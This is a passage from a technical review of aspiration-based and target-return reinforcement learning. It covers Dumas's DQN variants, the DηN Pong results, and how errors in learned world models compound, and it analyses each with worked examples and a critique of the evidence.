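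With λ = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning, and with λ = 0 the agent minimizes its return. According to Dumas, another intern proved that the version with a table instead of a network converges for every λ.

The user cannot generally tell from λ what return to expect. In the iterated bandit, the expected return rises linearly with λ because the agent gets the same fraction of the possible gain in each round. This can fail when actions influence the next state. Dumas gives an example with two decisions in a row. The first action either ends the episode with nothing or leads to a second state, where the agent can get 0 or 20. In the second state, its expected return is 20λ. At the start, it therefore chooses between 0 and 20λ and again aims for the fraction λ, so its overall expected return is λ · 20λ = 20λ².

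Setting λ to 0.5 in this example yields 5, not 10. A user who wants 10 would have to know the structure of the task to work out that λ should be about 0.71. The distortion grows with the number of decisions. If reaching a reward takes ten such decisions, even λ = 0.9 yields 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent of the maximum.

The experiments showed the same pattern. The return rose linearly with λ in the bandit and roughly with the square of λ in the boat race. In the empty grid the curve also looked quadratic, but it was noisy and dropped at λ = 1, where the agent is an ordinary DQN. Further tests showed that DQN was unstable in this task, and Dumas had no time to tune its settings. The later failures in the empty grid are weak evidence against aspirations, since DQN had not mastered the task either.

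One could measure the curve for each task and look up the right λ. But a fixed λ also causes unnecessary randomness. In the earlier example of buying one apple over two days, the agent would have to toss a coin each day. The only certainty is that an agent with λ below 1 does not maximize, and Dumas points out that it might still come close enough to maximizing to exploit a flawed reward.

### AR-DQN: learning the values and the bounds together

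In the second version, the user sets the aspiration for the whole episode and the agent passes it on by rescaling. AR stands for aspiration rescaling. The agent trains three networks at the same time. One estimates Q(s, a), the return that the agent itself will get. The other two estimate the bounds:

Q+(s, a) = expected value of [reward + highest Q(s′, a′)]

Q−(s, a) = expected value of [reward + lowest Q(s′, a′)]

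The agent needs separate networks for the bounds because it has no world model. Computing the bounds from Q would require the probability of each state that can follow an action.

These bounds are computed by looking one step ahead and using Q beyond that step, whereas the bounds in SatisfIA's algorithm come from one policy that maximizes at every step and another that minimizes at every step. The relative aspiration is the position of Q(s, a) between Q−(s, a) and Q+(s, a), and the agent takes the value at the same relative position between the lowest and highest Q in the next state.

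This makes learning circular. Q depends on the agent's later behavior, that behavior depends on the agent's aspirations, and the aspirations depend on all three networks. The network for Q also receives only the state as input, not the current aspiration. If the agent reaches the same state with a high aspiration in one episode and a low one in another, it has to use the same Q estimate for both. Changing the initial aspiration requires retraining the agent.

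#### How training went wrong

Rescaling was unstable, mainly because the early estimates are poor. They lead the agent to bad strategies, and as it explores less, it gets stuck with one and misses its target.

In the bandit, the estimates of what the agent could still achieve were too low. Suppose an agent aims for a total of 5, but its network estimates that the chosen action will bring in only 1. The rescaled aspiration might then be 0.9, about 4 points below the original target, even though that target may be attainable.

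Dumas's correction keeps the difference. Without discounting, the next aspiration is

e(s′) = e(s) − Q(s, a) + rescaled aspiration,

which in the example is 5 − 1 + 0.9 = 4.9. If the estimates are exact and the aspiration is feasible, the added term e(s) − Q(s, a) averages to zero over the agent's random choice of action, so on average the corrected rule agrees with plain rescaling. But it can produce an aspiration outside the next state's feasibility interval, which plain rescaling never does.

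As a side effect, the correction made the agent behave like a maximizer early in training. When the aspiration is above every estimated value, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Nearly all estimates are low at that stage, so this happens for almost any aspiration.

#### Blending the two rules

The corrected rule closely resembles the subtraction rule, except that it subtracts the reward the networks expected, which is estimated by Q(s, a) minus the rescaled aspiration, instead of the reward the agent received. Dumas therefore introduced a setting ρ that blends the two rules, with ρ = 0 for pure subtraction and ρ = 1 for corrected rescaling. A second setting, μ, smooths λ from one step to the next to keep the agent from swinging between maximizing and minimizing.

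For each combination of ρ and μ, he trained agents with ten different aspirations and combined the squared gaps between aspiration and average return into one error score. A small ρ was crucial for a low error, while μ had no predictable effect. Agents thus came closer to their aspirations when they relied on the rewards they had received rather than on the networks' predictions.

### LRAR-DQN: training the bounds first

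The third version, LRAR (local relative aspiration rescaling), removes the circular dependency by training the bounds before introducing any aspiration. It came at the end of the internship, and Dumas did not have time to explore it fully.

1. The agent trains two LRA-DQN networks separately, one with a low λ for Q− and one with a high λ for Q+.
2. It needs no third network. The value of an action is the current aspiration itself if this lies between Q−(s, a) and Q+(s, a), and otherwise the nearer of the two.
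3. When the agent acts, it clips its aspiration to the state's interval, mixes actions so that their values average to the aspiration, and passes the aspiration on.

This is very close to SatisfIA's algorithm with learned bounds. The user can change the aspiration without retraining, and any learning method can supply the bounds. The agent can also use safety criteria to choose among suitable mixtures.

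In the bandit and the boat race, both bounding agents had settled on their final behavior after 100,000 training steps, but the value estimates were still too low. At that point the subtraction rule did better than the rescaling rule. After 1 million steps, the subtraction rule's results were unchanged and the rescaling rule had caught up.

This result supports Dumas's diagnosis, because only the training time changed, and the rule that needs accurate values improved while the rule that depends on them less did not. It also shows that rescaling can work with neural networks, at least in two small tasks, but not that it is better than subtraction in any task. A good test of that would need a task with the kind of chance event that makes subtraction fail, such as a bus that may be late.

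In the empty grid, LRAR-DQN did poorly.

### Why behavior settles before the values do

Dumas does not explain why the estimates were still too low when the behavior had already settled. The way DQN learns suggests one reason.

For example, a bandit might have 50 rounds and two arms, one paying 1 and the other nothing. All estimates start at 0. In the first training cycle, the target network outputs zeros, so the network learns only the immediate rewards, 1 and 0. This ranks the arms correctly, so a maximizer would play perfectly from then on, but the estimate of the best possible total is 1 instead of 50. Each time the agent refreshes the target network and learns the new targets, the estimates include the reward from one more round. After ten cycles, the estimate for the first round is 10.

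Suppose an aspiration-based agent uses these partly learned bounds to aim for a total of 5. While more than ten rounds remain, it takes its feasibility interval to be [0, 10], no matter how much it has collected, so the rescaling rule keeps its relative aspiration at about one half on average. If it picks evenly between the arms whenever both allow its aspiration, it collects an average of half a point per round for the first 40 rounds. Its bounds are correct only in the last ten rounds, where it collects the 5 points it aimed for, bringing its average total to 25, five times its aspiration.

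The error formula gives the same excess. The upper bound's residual is 1 in each of the first 40 rounds, the lower bound's is 0, and λ averages one half, so the agent exceeds its aspiration by 20.

An agent with the same bounds that uses the subtraction rule subtracts each reward from its aspiration of 5, then chooses the arm that pays nothing once it reaches 0, so it ends with exactly 5. With an aspiration of 25, the gap between the two agents grows from 20 points to 25. The rescaling agent clips its aspiration to 10, the top of the interval, and therefore maximizes until the end, which yields 50. The subtracting agent takes the better arm until it has collected 15, when the remaining 10 is feasible, and ends with 25.

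Low estimates here cause the rescaling agent to collect far too much. That would be worse than collecting too little in a task where the metric stands for something dangerous in large amounts, such as a drug dose.

### Networks trained in the wrong places

For the empty grid, Dumas suspects a different cause but did not test it. The network for Q− appeared to learn mostly from episodes in which the agent lingered in the top left corner, and the network for Q+ from episodes in which it headed for the exit. An agent that aims for something in between needs both estimates in the same states, but each network may have had little training on the states that were common in the other's training.

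An intermediate aspiration is especially awkward in this task. Before scaling, the reward for reaching the goal is 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the allowed time used. To get 0.5 in a single episode, the agent must reach the goal after about 56 percent of that time, so it has to linger in the middle of the room, which neither the fast agent nor the idle one has much reason to do. Alternatively, it can average 0.5 by reaching the goal quickly in some episodes and letting the time run out in others.

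The task may also violate the assumption, made in SatisfIA's proof of the theorem, that the time is part of the state. As Dumas describes it, the agent observes a code for each tile of the grid. If it sees nothing else, it cannot tell how much time has passed, so it cannot know what reaching the goal is still worth. An agent that has to arrive at the right moment needs this information, though a maximizer does not, because in this task arriving sooner is always better.

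### False intervals from noisy estimates

Noisy estimates widen the feasibility interval at both ends, as in the earlier example with four equally good actions. If the errors in that example are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 1.03 too high on average and the lowest 1.03 too low. The estimated interval is then about 2.06 wide on average, although the true interval is a single point. With ten actions, the average error at each end grows to 1.54.

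The bias can also build up, because the inflated value of one state enters the target for the state before it. If each step adds new errors of the same size, the upper bound can be about 10 too high at the start of a ten-step episode.

LRAR-DQN allows moderate bounds, which reduce this bias. With a relative aspiration λ, the average error in the four-action example is (2λ − 1) · 1.03, which gives 1.03 for a maximizer (λ = 1), 0.62 for λ = 0.8, and 0 for λ = 0.5. Setting λ somewhat above 0 for the lower bound reduces its bias in the same way. However, the agent can then no longer use aspirations near the extremes.

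This bias was probably not the main problem in Dumas's experiments, because it raises the upper estimates and the ones he observed were too low. Correcting only for overestimation would not have helped and might have made matters worse.

### Possible remedies and the evidence for them

#### Double estimators and ensembles

Double Q-learning reduces the overestimation in the upper bound, and applying the same method to the worst-looking action would correct the lower bound as well. Another option is an ensemble, which combines several networks. Averaging four networks with independent errors of equal size halves the noise and shrinks the false interval from ±1.03 to about ±0.51. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the networks share, such as values that have not finished growing.

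Çiftçi (2025) compared several of these methods with a new one, Sat-EnQ. It first trains four small networks whose targets cannot rise more than a fixed margin above the agent's recent returns. It then transfers their average to a larger network and trains that network with Double DQN. The table shows the results for CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart. A run counts as failed if its return is below half the optimum.

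| Method | How it differs from DQN | Average return | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | | 249 | 50% |
| Double DQN | Selects and evaluates actions with different networks | 287 | 40% |
| Bootstrapped DQN | Trains ten networks on different data | 268 | 40% |
| Maxmin Q-learning | Uses an ensemble for pessimistic estimates | 301 | 35% |
| Sat-EnQ | Limits the targets early in training | 354 | 0% |

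These numbers are weak evidence. Çiftçi used ten runs per method unless stated otherwise, and returns varied widely, with a standard deviation of 238 for DQN and 205 for Double DQN. The mean returns of these two methods differ by 38, with a standard error of about 100. Sat-EnQ leads DQN by 105, with a standard error of about 85. A failure rate of 35 percent is also impossible with ten runs.

More importantly, the table compares the agents' returns, and a maximizer can get a high return even when its value estimates are badly scaled. An aspiration-based agent needs accurate estimates, and these results do not show how far each method's estimates are from the true values.

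Sat-EnQ also has a drawback as a source of bounds. Çiftçi proves that limiting the targets reduces their variance, but a capped estimate is generally not the value of any policy, so it violates the Bellman equation wherever the cap applies. On Acrobot, a swing-up task with rare rewards, Sat-EnQ got the lowest possible return of −500 in every run, while DQN averaged −80. Çiftçi attributes this to the cautious updates, which kept the agent from exploring enough to find the rewards. The empty grid also has rare rewards, so it might cause the same problem.

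#### Evaluating a fixed policy

Dima and colleagues suggest learning the reference policies and their values with methods such as deep expected SARSA. Its target is

y = reward + γ · (average Q(s′, a′), weighted by how often the policy takes each a′).

When the policy is fixed in advance, the agent no longer takes the maximum of noisy estimates. In the example with four equal actions, the errors then average to zero for any fixed policy. The theorem holds with the values of any fixed reference policies as bounds, so it still applies if these policies are not quite the best and worst possible ones.

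Dima and colleagues report that preliminary experiments with a single metric suggest this is viable, but they give no figures. Evaluating a fixed policy is not easy either, as Fujimoto and colleagues found in their robot tasks.

The approach fits Dumas's observations well. His bounding agents had settled on their behavior after 100,000 steps, so one could then freeze their policies and spend the remaining training only on their values. One could also run each frozen policy many times and train a network on the returns it achieved. This avoids the slow growth from one target network to the next, because each recorded return already covers the rest of the episode. But it requires many runs, which must start from the states that the aspiration-based agent will reach.

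#### Training on the agent's own states

To deal with the problem he suspected in the empty grid, Dumas proposes training both bounding networks further while the LRAR-DQN agent chooses the actions. One could give the agent a random aspiration in each episode, store all its steps in one replay buffer and train both networks on that buffer, since the networks' targets do not depend on which policy collected the data.

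Some circularity would return, because better bounds change the agent's behavior and thus the states it visits. It would be milder than in AR-DQN, where the aspirations also enter the learning targets. This remedy directly addresses the residuals that matter, those on the agent's own path, but Dumas did not get to try it.

### Aspirations that only guide exploration

Several other deep learning methods use the terms "aspiration" or "satisficing" for agents that still aim to maximize return and use a target only to help decide when to explore.

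Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, present one called RS². It extends to deep networks the rule that Shinriki and colleagues analyze for simple repeated choices. The designer sets a target return for the episode, and the agent computes an aspiration level for each state from it:

level = β · target + (1 − β) · (highest Q(s, a))

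Here β is the fraction by which the agent's recent average return falls short of the target. If the target is 195 and the agent has recently averaged 97.5, β is 0.5 and the level lies halfway between 195 and the highest estimated value. While no action reaches this level, the agent tends to explore. Once its returns meet the target, β is 0, the level equals the highest estimated value, and the agent favors the action with that value. RS² only determines how the agent chooses actions during training, while a DQN does the learning.

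Tsuboya and colleagues averaged results over 100 simulations for each of two tasks. In CartPole, RS² consistently earned more reward than an ordinary DQN and a DQN with a standard exploration bonus. In a navigation task with 49 possible end points and a reward at only one of them, RS² reached an average return of 0.8 after about 100,000 episodes, while the DQN with the bonus needed about 200,000.

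These results concern learning speed. The targets were 195 out of a possible 200 in CartPole and 1 out of 1 in the navigation task, so meeting them meant nearly or exactly maximizing. Neither task could show whether the agent would stop at a moderate level, and nothing in the method would make it do so, because the rule gives higher scores to higher values even when every action's value is above the level.

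The same is true of similar later work. Shinriki and colleagues judge their agents by regret, the loss compared with always taking the best action, so an agent that meets a moderate aspiration exactly would have high regret. *Adaptive, Satisficing Exploration* (2026), a senior thesis at Princeton, uses satisficing policies as a step toward an optimal one. Sat-EnQ also ends its training as a maximizer.

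### What has followed since 2023

Two preprint searches on 4 December 2026 found no further experiments by SatisfIA with deep networks. They did not cover the project's code repositories, so unpublished results may exist. As of 2 January 2026, SatisfIA's website listed two team members working on deep reinforcement learning and two on deep learning, but no results from them. According to the site, the project was also looking for funding.

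The project's priorities explain part of this gap. Heitzig describes its planning approach as a complement to Decision Transformer, a learning method in which the user specifies the return a network should achieve. The only later sign of learned bounds is the preliminary experiments that Dima and colleagues mention. They give no figures, so it is unclear whether the experiments solved the problems Dumas found.

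Outside the project, *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) addresses a closely related problem and measures how far the true value of a chosen action lies from the requested return. This measure distinguishes poor choices from chance, which the return of a single episode cannot do. Dumas's experiments had no such measure, so they could not show whether a missed target came from the choice of actions or from the way the agent passed on its aspiration.

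The measure would need to change before it could suit aspiration-based agents. It treats a target as attainable only if a single action can match it or come arbitrarily close. If the shopping robot could only stay at home for 0 apples or walk to the market for at least 3, a target of 2.5 would count as unattainable. SatisfIA's algorithm meets this target by mixing the two actions, but either action, judged alone, would look like a mistake. The measure would have to compare the target with the average value of the mixture.

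Other researchers have trained deep networks to steer each episode of Pong to a chosen score, rather than aiming for that score on average.

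## Steering each episode to a chosen score with deep networks

The Pong agent is DηN (pronounced "din"), short for Deep η-Networks. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) introduces it as a proof of concept for a theory of how to control the whole distribution of an agent's returns. A user can give the same trained agent a different target return in each episode, and the agent tries to get as close to that target as possible.

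### How DηN works

DηN extends QR-DQN, a deep Q-network that predicts a distribution of returns instead of an average. DηN adds one input to the network and changes how the agent picks actions.

The new input is the stock, a running total that starts at minus the target and changes with every reward. If c is the current stock and γ the discount factor, the next stock is

c′ = (c + reward) / γ.

Without discounting, an agent that should collect three apples starts with a stock of −3. After one apple the stock is −2, and after three it is 0. The stock is the negative of what the agent still has to collect, so this is the subtraction rule with the sign reversed.

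Unlike the Q network in Dumas's AR-DQN, DηN's network takes this number as input, so the agent can learn to act differently in the same position depending on how much it still needs. Pires and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of goals that includes hitting a target, an agent that uses only the state and the stock can do as well as one that remembers its entire history.

For each action, the network outputs a list of estimated quantiles of the return from that point on. If there are four, they estimate the returns that lie 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5 percent of the way up the distribution. Training produces these estimates by penalizing them differently for being too low than for being too high. For the highest of the four, an estimate that is too low is penalized seven times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the estimate settles where about seven in eight returns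 fall below it.

The agent then computes an expected distance for each action:

expected distance = average of |c + q| over the action's quantiles q.

The agent takes the action with the smallest expected distance, apart from some random actions during training. It can't calculate expected distance from the average return alone. Suppose the agent needs three more apples, one action always yields three, and another yields zero or six with equal probability. Both actions yield three on average, but their expected distances are 0 and 3.

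The learning step resembles DQN's. After each action, the agent finds the best action in the next state with the next stock. It takes that action's predicted quantiles from a slowly changing copy of the network, multiplies them by γ and adds the reward. It then adjusts its prediction for the original action toward the result. DηN therefore has no feasibility intervals or relative aspiration, and it does not mix a higher and a lower action to reach the desired average.

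### The right average or a close result every time

SatisfIA's theorem is about the average score over many episodes. DηN instead minimizes the expected distance between each episode's score and the target, so a surplus in one episode cannot make up for a shortfall in another.

In the earlier example of buying one apple over two days, the agent that tosses a coin each day ends up with one apple on average, but its average distance from one apple is 1/2. An ideal agent of DηN's kind always ends up with exactly one, because its stock on the second day is 0 if it has already bought an apple and −1 if it has not, so it buys only in the second case. SatisfIA's actual algorithm does equally well here, although the theorem does not require it to.

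The two goals can also conflict. The shopping robot's market sells apples in packs of three, so no single trip can yield 2.5. A robot that minimizes the distance from 2.5 always buys one pack, so it brings home 3 apples every time, 0.5 too many. SatisfIA's algorithm can meet the average of 2.5 by having the robot stay home one time in six, but the average distance is then 0.83. If a household sent the robot out every week with the same target, the distance-minimizing robot would bring home 26 apples too many in a year.

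The robot's behavior also depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the target is 10 apples, and one week in ten a neighbor brings 10 more after the robot has finished shopping. A robot that minimizes the absolute distance, as DηN does, buys 10 apples. It ends up with exactly 10 in nine weeks out of ten, and with 11 on average. A robot that minimizes the squared distance buys 9, which brings the average to 10 but never gives exactly 10 in any week. The expected squared distance is the variance plus the square of the gap between average and target, so it penalizes both. Pires and colleagues' theory covers squared distance for tasks with a fixed maximum length, and absolute distance for both those tasks and endless discounted ones.

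The same approach works for ranges. The agent keeps one stock for each end of the range and minimizes the expected amount by which its return falls outside it. This expected amount is zero only if the return lands in the range with probability one. The earlier gamble between an ice age and a hothouse climate would do very badly by this measure, because both outcomes lie far outside the range.

### Results in small grids

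Pires and colleagues first tested DηN on a 4 × 4 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and can move in four directions or stay where it is. Each step that ends in the top right corner yields 2, and each step that ends in the bottom left corner yields −1. To get a total of 7, the agent has to visit both corners, because rewards of 2 alone add up to an even number.

Pires and colleagues trained 30 agents independently and ran each one for 200 episodes per target. The agents averaged 6.95 when asked for 7.00, 3.00 when asked for 3.00, and −7.87 when asked for −8.00. The average distance between an episode's score and its target was at most 0.15 for all eight targets. This test is stricter than Dumas's because they measured the distance in each episode before averaging, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel out.

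Much of the remaining error probably comes from discounting. With γ = 0.997, each reward is worth slightly less than one received a step earlier, so agents often can't hit a round total exactly. To check this, Pires and colleagues asked each agent for a return it had just produced. The agents then missed by less than 0.031 in every episode.

Another grid had no negative reward and a much stronger discount of γ = 1/2. The agents hit all five targets, from 1.00 down to 0.06, with an average distance that rounds to 0.00. They appear to wait for the right moment to collect their reward, which they can do by using the stock. With a target of 0.25, the stock starts at −0.25 and doubles with every step that brings no reward, to −0.5, −1 and −2. A reward of 2 then brings it to exactly 0, so the agent should step onto the rewarding cell when the stock reaches −2. The agent can therefore use the stock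 to track elapsed time, which Dumas's agents may have had no way to do in the empty grid.

Pires and colleagues drew the starting stock at random from a range for each training episode, which they call essential for training to work. An agent that always trained with a target of 3 would rarely see the stocks that arise on the way to −8, so its predictions for those stocks would be guesses.

### When the predictions are wrong

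DηN can also pursue other goals, and tests of these show the effects of inaccurate predictions more clearly. In one test, the agent was meant to avoid bad outcomes by maximizing its average return over the worst fraction τ of episodes. The grid had a safe exit worth 1 and a risky exit worth 3, surrounded by cells that subtracted 2 from the return half of the time. The agents mostly behaved as intended, choosing the safe exit when τ was small and the risky one more often as τ grew. But some episodes ended with a return of zero, a poor result for any τ.

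For this goal, the agent uses its own predictions to search for a suitable starting stock instead of receiving a target from the user. It then tries to minimize the expected amount by which its total falls short of zero. An error in the predictions can make this shortfall appear to be zero for every action, so the agent picks at random. Meanwhile, dividing by γ makes a negative stock slightly more negative at each step, until no future reward can make up for it and the agent has no useful basis for choosing.

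An agent with an exact target is less prone to this problem than one with a target range, because the distance |c + q| changes with every change in the return. Every return inside a range counts as equally good, so if the agent wrongly predicts that all actions lead to returns inside the range, it has no reason to prefer the right one.

In another test, the agent had to finish quickly but also collect at least a given amount. The objective penalized each step by 1 and each unit of shortfall by 50. When the required amount was 0, the best route took 5 steps, and the agents needed 5.87 on average. When Pires and colleagues raised the shortfall penalty from 50 to 500, the average rose to 12.07 steps because the agents first collected a reward they did not need. The change should hardly matter to an agent with accurate predictions, since the best route has no shortfall. Pires and colleagues attribute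 the detour to the agents predicting small shortfalls that did not exist, which the larger penalty magnified.

### Results in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and a player scores when the ball gets past the opponent. The agent plays against a game-controlled opponent and receives a reward of 1 when it scores and −1 when the opponent scores. Agents normally learn to win by as much as possible, but DηN had to produce a chosen return, which sometimes meant letting the opponent score.

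Pires and colleagues cut the episodes from 30 minutes to 25 seconds, or 375 steps, because of the discount factor of 0.997. A point scored after 25 seconds changes the return by only 0.32, and one scored after a minute by only 0.07, so by then the agent could hardly influence its result. Because of the discount, the targets also aren't score differences as a player would count them. A return of about 2 could come from two points right at the start or from four later points that each count for half.

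The results are averages over 12 independently trained agents:

| Requested return | Average return | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

For six of the seven targets, the average distance between an episode's return and the target was smaller than the value of a single point at the end of the episode. With a target of −1, the average return was off by 0.03, but the typical episode missed by 0.19, so errors in both directions largely cancelled in the average.

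#### Reusing experience for other targets

Varying the starting stock was no longer enough in Pong. The episodes were over 20 times as long as in the grids, and Pires and colleagues suspected that the agent saw too little variety in its stocks late in an episode. They therefore added a step they call stock editing. Before each update, they drew new starting stocks between −9 and 9 for the recorded sequences of steps and recalculated the later stocks from the rewards. The edited sequences are still valid because the ball and the paddles move the same way whatever the agent is aiming for. Without stock editing, they could not reproduce the results in the table.

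Dumas suspected a lack of relevant training data in the empty grid. Stock editing reduces this problem by pairing every recorded state with many different stocks, but it cannot add states that the agent never reached, such as a late position after a series of early points.

#### The target it missed

Pires and colleagues suspect that the agents failed at 4 because the data contained too few episodes with returns that high. A return of −4 is easier to practice, since the agent only has to let the ball through. They did not establish whether any policy can reach 4 in 25 seconds, so the target may also have been infeasible. SatisfIA's algorithm would check feasibility before the first step. DηN has no such check, but its predictions could provide one, because the expected distance of the best first action is a forecast of how far the agent will miss the target.

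#### How far Pong reaches

The Pong results show that a network can learn to hit a range of targets from screen images over hundreds of steps, which is well beyond Dumas's bandit and small grids. But Pong is a favorable case. Rewards are frequent and easy to count, the opponent never changes, and the agent can play as many practice games as it needs. It can also adjust its score until late in the episode, since it can nearly always concede another point. A task with rare rewards or a large chance event near the end would be a harder test. Pires and colleagues did not compare DηN with any other method in Pong, so the results do not show whether predicting whole distributions is necessary there.

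### Is precise aim just another kind of maximizing?

Under SatisfIA's definition, DηN still maximizes, because it searches for the action that scores best on an objective function, which in this case is closeness to a target.

Pires and colleagues even prove that such a goal is equivalent to an ordinary reward. Without discounting, the reward for a step is

|c| − |c + reward|,

which is the amount by which the step reduces the distance to the target. An agent that should collect three apples gets 1 for each of the first three and −1 for each one after that. Any method that maximizes rewards could then pursue the target, as long as it sees the stock.

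Such an agent might take extreme measures to remove uncertainty. Suppose a robot should bring home three apples, and the market sells out one day in a hundred. If the robot walks there and buys a pack of three, it misses its target by 0.03 apples on average. If it could remove this risk by blocking the entrance for all other customers, its expected distance from the target would drop to zero, and its objective includes no penalty for doing so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this problem, in which an agent sacrifices whatever its objective leaves out. A robot that only needs to bring home three apples on average has no reason to block the entrance. It can accept the risk and buy a second pack on about one percent of the days when apples are available.

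The robot has very little to gain by blocking the entrance. The distance cannot fall below zero, so blocking the entrance is worth at most 0.03 apples to the robot, and any larger penalty on drastic measures would be enough to prevent it. A robot that wants as many apples as possible might gain hundreds by the same method, and a designer would have to guess in advance how large a penalty would outweigh that gain.

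This reply depends on three things. Someone has to include the penalty, which means knowing roughly what counts as drastic. The predictions have to be accurate, since an error of 0.05 apples would exceed everything at stake, and the experiment with the time limit shows how easily errors can reverse such a close comparison. The target also has to be within reach, because if every possible return lies below it, minimizing the distance is the same as maximizing the return. This happened in Pong with a target of 4. The average distance equals the average shortfall, which means that practically every episode ended below the target, and the agent had no reason to do anything but win by as much as it could.

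A designer could reduce the pressure further by letting the agent accept any action with an expected distance below, say, 0.1, and choose among these actions by a safety criterion. The robot would then have no reason to block the entrance, because walking to the market would be good enough. The agent would be slightly less precise but would regain some of the free choice that SatisfIA's algorithm has. Pires and colleagues did not test such a rule.

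The objection is therefore right about what kind of algorithm DηN is, but a reachable target makes the algorithm much less dangerous than an open-ended goal would. An agent that aims for an average score isn't pushed to remove uncertainty, but it can gamble between very high and very low scores. Whether the gambling or the push to remove uncertainty is worse depends on the task. For a one-time decision, such as the climate example, gambling seems more dangerous.

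### Work since DηN

Several later papers build on similar ideas, but most use deep networks for other goals. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) extends the theory of the stock to other forms of discounting. This could help with long episodes, where DηN's discount factor gave late rewards almost no weight. The paper also bounds the loss from imperfect predictions for a class of risk-sensitive goals. In this bound, the errors from each step add up over the episode, much as the residuals do for an aspiration-based agent.

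Moghimi and colleagues tested their agent on 50 Atari games, with three training runs per game. It did better than a version with inconsistent discounting in 39 of the games, with a median improvement of 18 percent. The tests cover many more games than Pong, but the agents were trying to maximize their discounted return, so the tests didn't measure how well they could hit a target.

*Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) describes a network that predicts the joint distribution of several returns from screen images, whereas DηN predicts each return separately and cannot represent how they depend on one another. But the agent still uses the joint predictions to maximize, in this case a weighted sum of the expected returns. Decision Transformers are another way to reach a chosen score, although *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*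 (2025) looks for the prompts that produce expert play in 39 Atari games.

The method in *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* (Bäuerle and Vasileiadis, 2026) is the closest successor in its aim. The user specifies an entire distribution of returns, and the agent tries to match it over many episodes. For example, the user could ask for 10 apples on average, with most results between 8 and 12. This combines the two goals from above, since it fixes the average and limits how far single episodes may stray. It also changes the incentive to remove uncertainty, because an agent that eliminated all chance would miss its target if the target distribution includes some spread.

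DηN cannot pursue such a goal. If the target is a return of 0 half of the time and 1 otherwise, always ending with 0 is exactly as far from the target as always ending with 1. Comparing the actions that lead to these returns one at a time therefore gives no reason to mix them, even though an even mixture matches the target. Bäuerle and Vasileiadis instead adjust the whole policy at once. Their network receives the state, the reward so far and random noise, which lets it learn to randomize. Training gradually reduces the gap between the distribution of returns the policy produces and the one the user wants.

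Bäuerle and Vasileiadis prove that, under certain conditions, training converges to a point where small changes to the network bring no improvement, though this need not be the best possible policy. Their examples include an investment problem and standard control tasks, all much smaller than an Atari game. The method needs a smooth model of the world to calculate how a small change in an action would affect later states and rewards, and they leave open how to build a good one.

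## Learned world models and partial observability

SatisfIA's theorem assumes the world model predicts transitions correctly. Misjudging the bus was a large error at a single step. A learned model is more likely to make small errors at every step, and it may have to predict hundreds of steps ahead.

### How small prediction errors add up

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how far such errors can shift an expected return. It compares the same policy in two worlds that have the same states and actions but slightly different transition probabilities. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove the tightest possible version. Suppose that at each step the model assigns at most a share δ of the probability to the wrong next states. If it predicts rewards correctly and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected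 returns over H steps differ by at most

H − (1 − (1 − δ)^H) / δ.

The proof bounds how much the predicted and real state distributions overlap. After one step they overlap by at least 1 − δ, and each further step preserves at least that share of the overlap, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − δ)^t. The non-overlapping part can change the reward at that step by at most 1. Summing 1 − (1 − δ)^t for t from 0 to H − 1 gives the formula.

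With δ = 0.001, the bound grows much faster than the number of steps:

| Steps | Largest shift in the expected return | Share of the maximum return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 4.8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 368 | 37% |

An error at the first of 100 steps can affect 99 later rewards, an error at the second can affect 98, and so on down to none at the last step. Adding these up, as in the older form of the lemma, gives 0.001 × (99 + 98 + … + 0) = 4.95. This is slightly too high because the sum can count the same misplaced probability more than once.

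The bound also limits how far an aspiration-based agent's expected return can be from its target. In the world that the agent's model describes, the theorem applies and the expected return is exactly e, so the same policy's expected return in the real world can differ from e by at most the amount in the table. The agent's memory of its aspiration doesn't change this, because the agent updates the aspiration by the same rule in both worlds. This argument combines two published proofs and is not itself a published theorem.

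In a simple worst case, the agent receives a reward of 1 at each of 100 steps, but its model predicts a 0.001 chance at each step of falling into a state that gives no further reward. The expected return under the model is 95.2. An agent with an aspiration of 95.2 would judge it feasible but end up with 100.

A different bound applies if the agent receives a reward only for ending in an acceptable state. According to a lemma in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), the probability of any set of final states is then off by at most H · δ, which is 0.1 in the 100-step example. An agent that aims for a 95 percent chance of ending in an acceptable state might have only about an 85 percent chance.

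Targets for an average degrade gradually as errors in the learned model grow. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026) point out in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* that a quantile can jump after a tiny change in the transition probabilities. If an episode yields 0 with probability 0.499 and 100 otherwise, the median is 100. Moving 0.002 of probability from 100 to 0 lowers the median to 0, but the average falls by only 0.2.

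#### The wrong kind of accuracy

Training usually doesn't minimize the error in the lemma. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that misplaced probability is hard to estimate or minimize directly, so researchers often train models to reduce the distance between the predicted and actual next states. The paper suggests that this mismatch, more than accumulating errors, gave learned models their bad reputation for long predictions.

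In the bus example, the robot reaches the market two times in three. A network trained to predict a single location by minimizing squared distance will predict a point two thirds of the way to the market, where the bus never leaves the robot. Any feasibility interval computed from that point would be useless.

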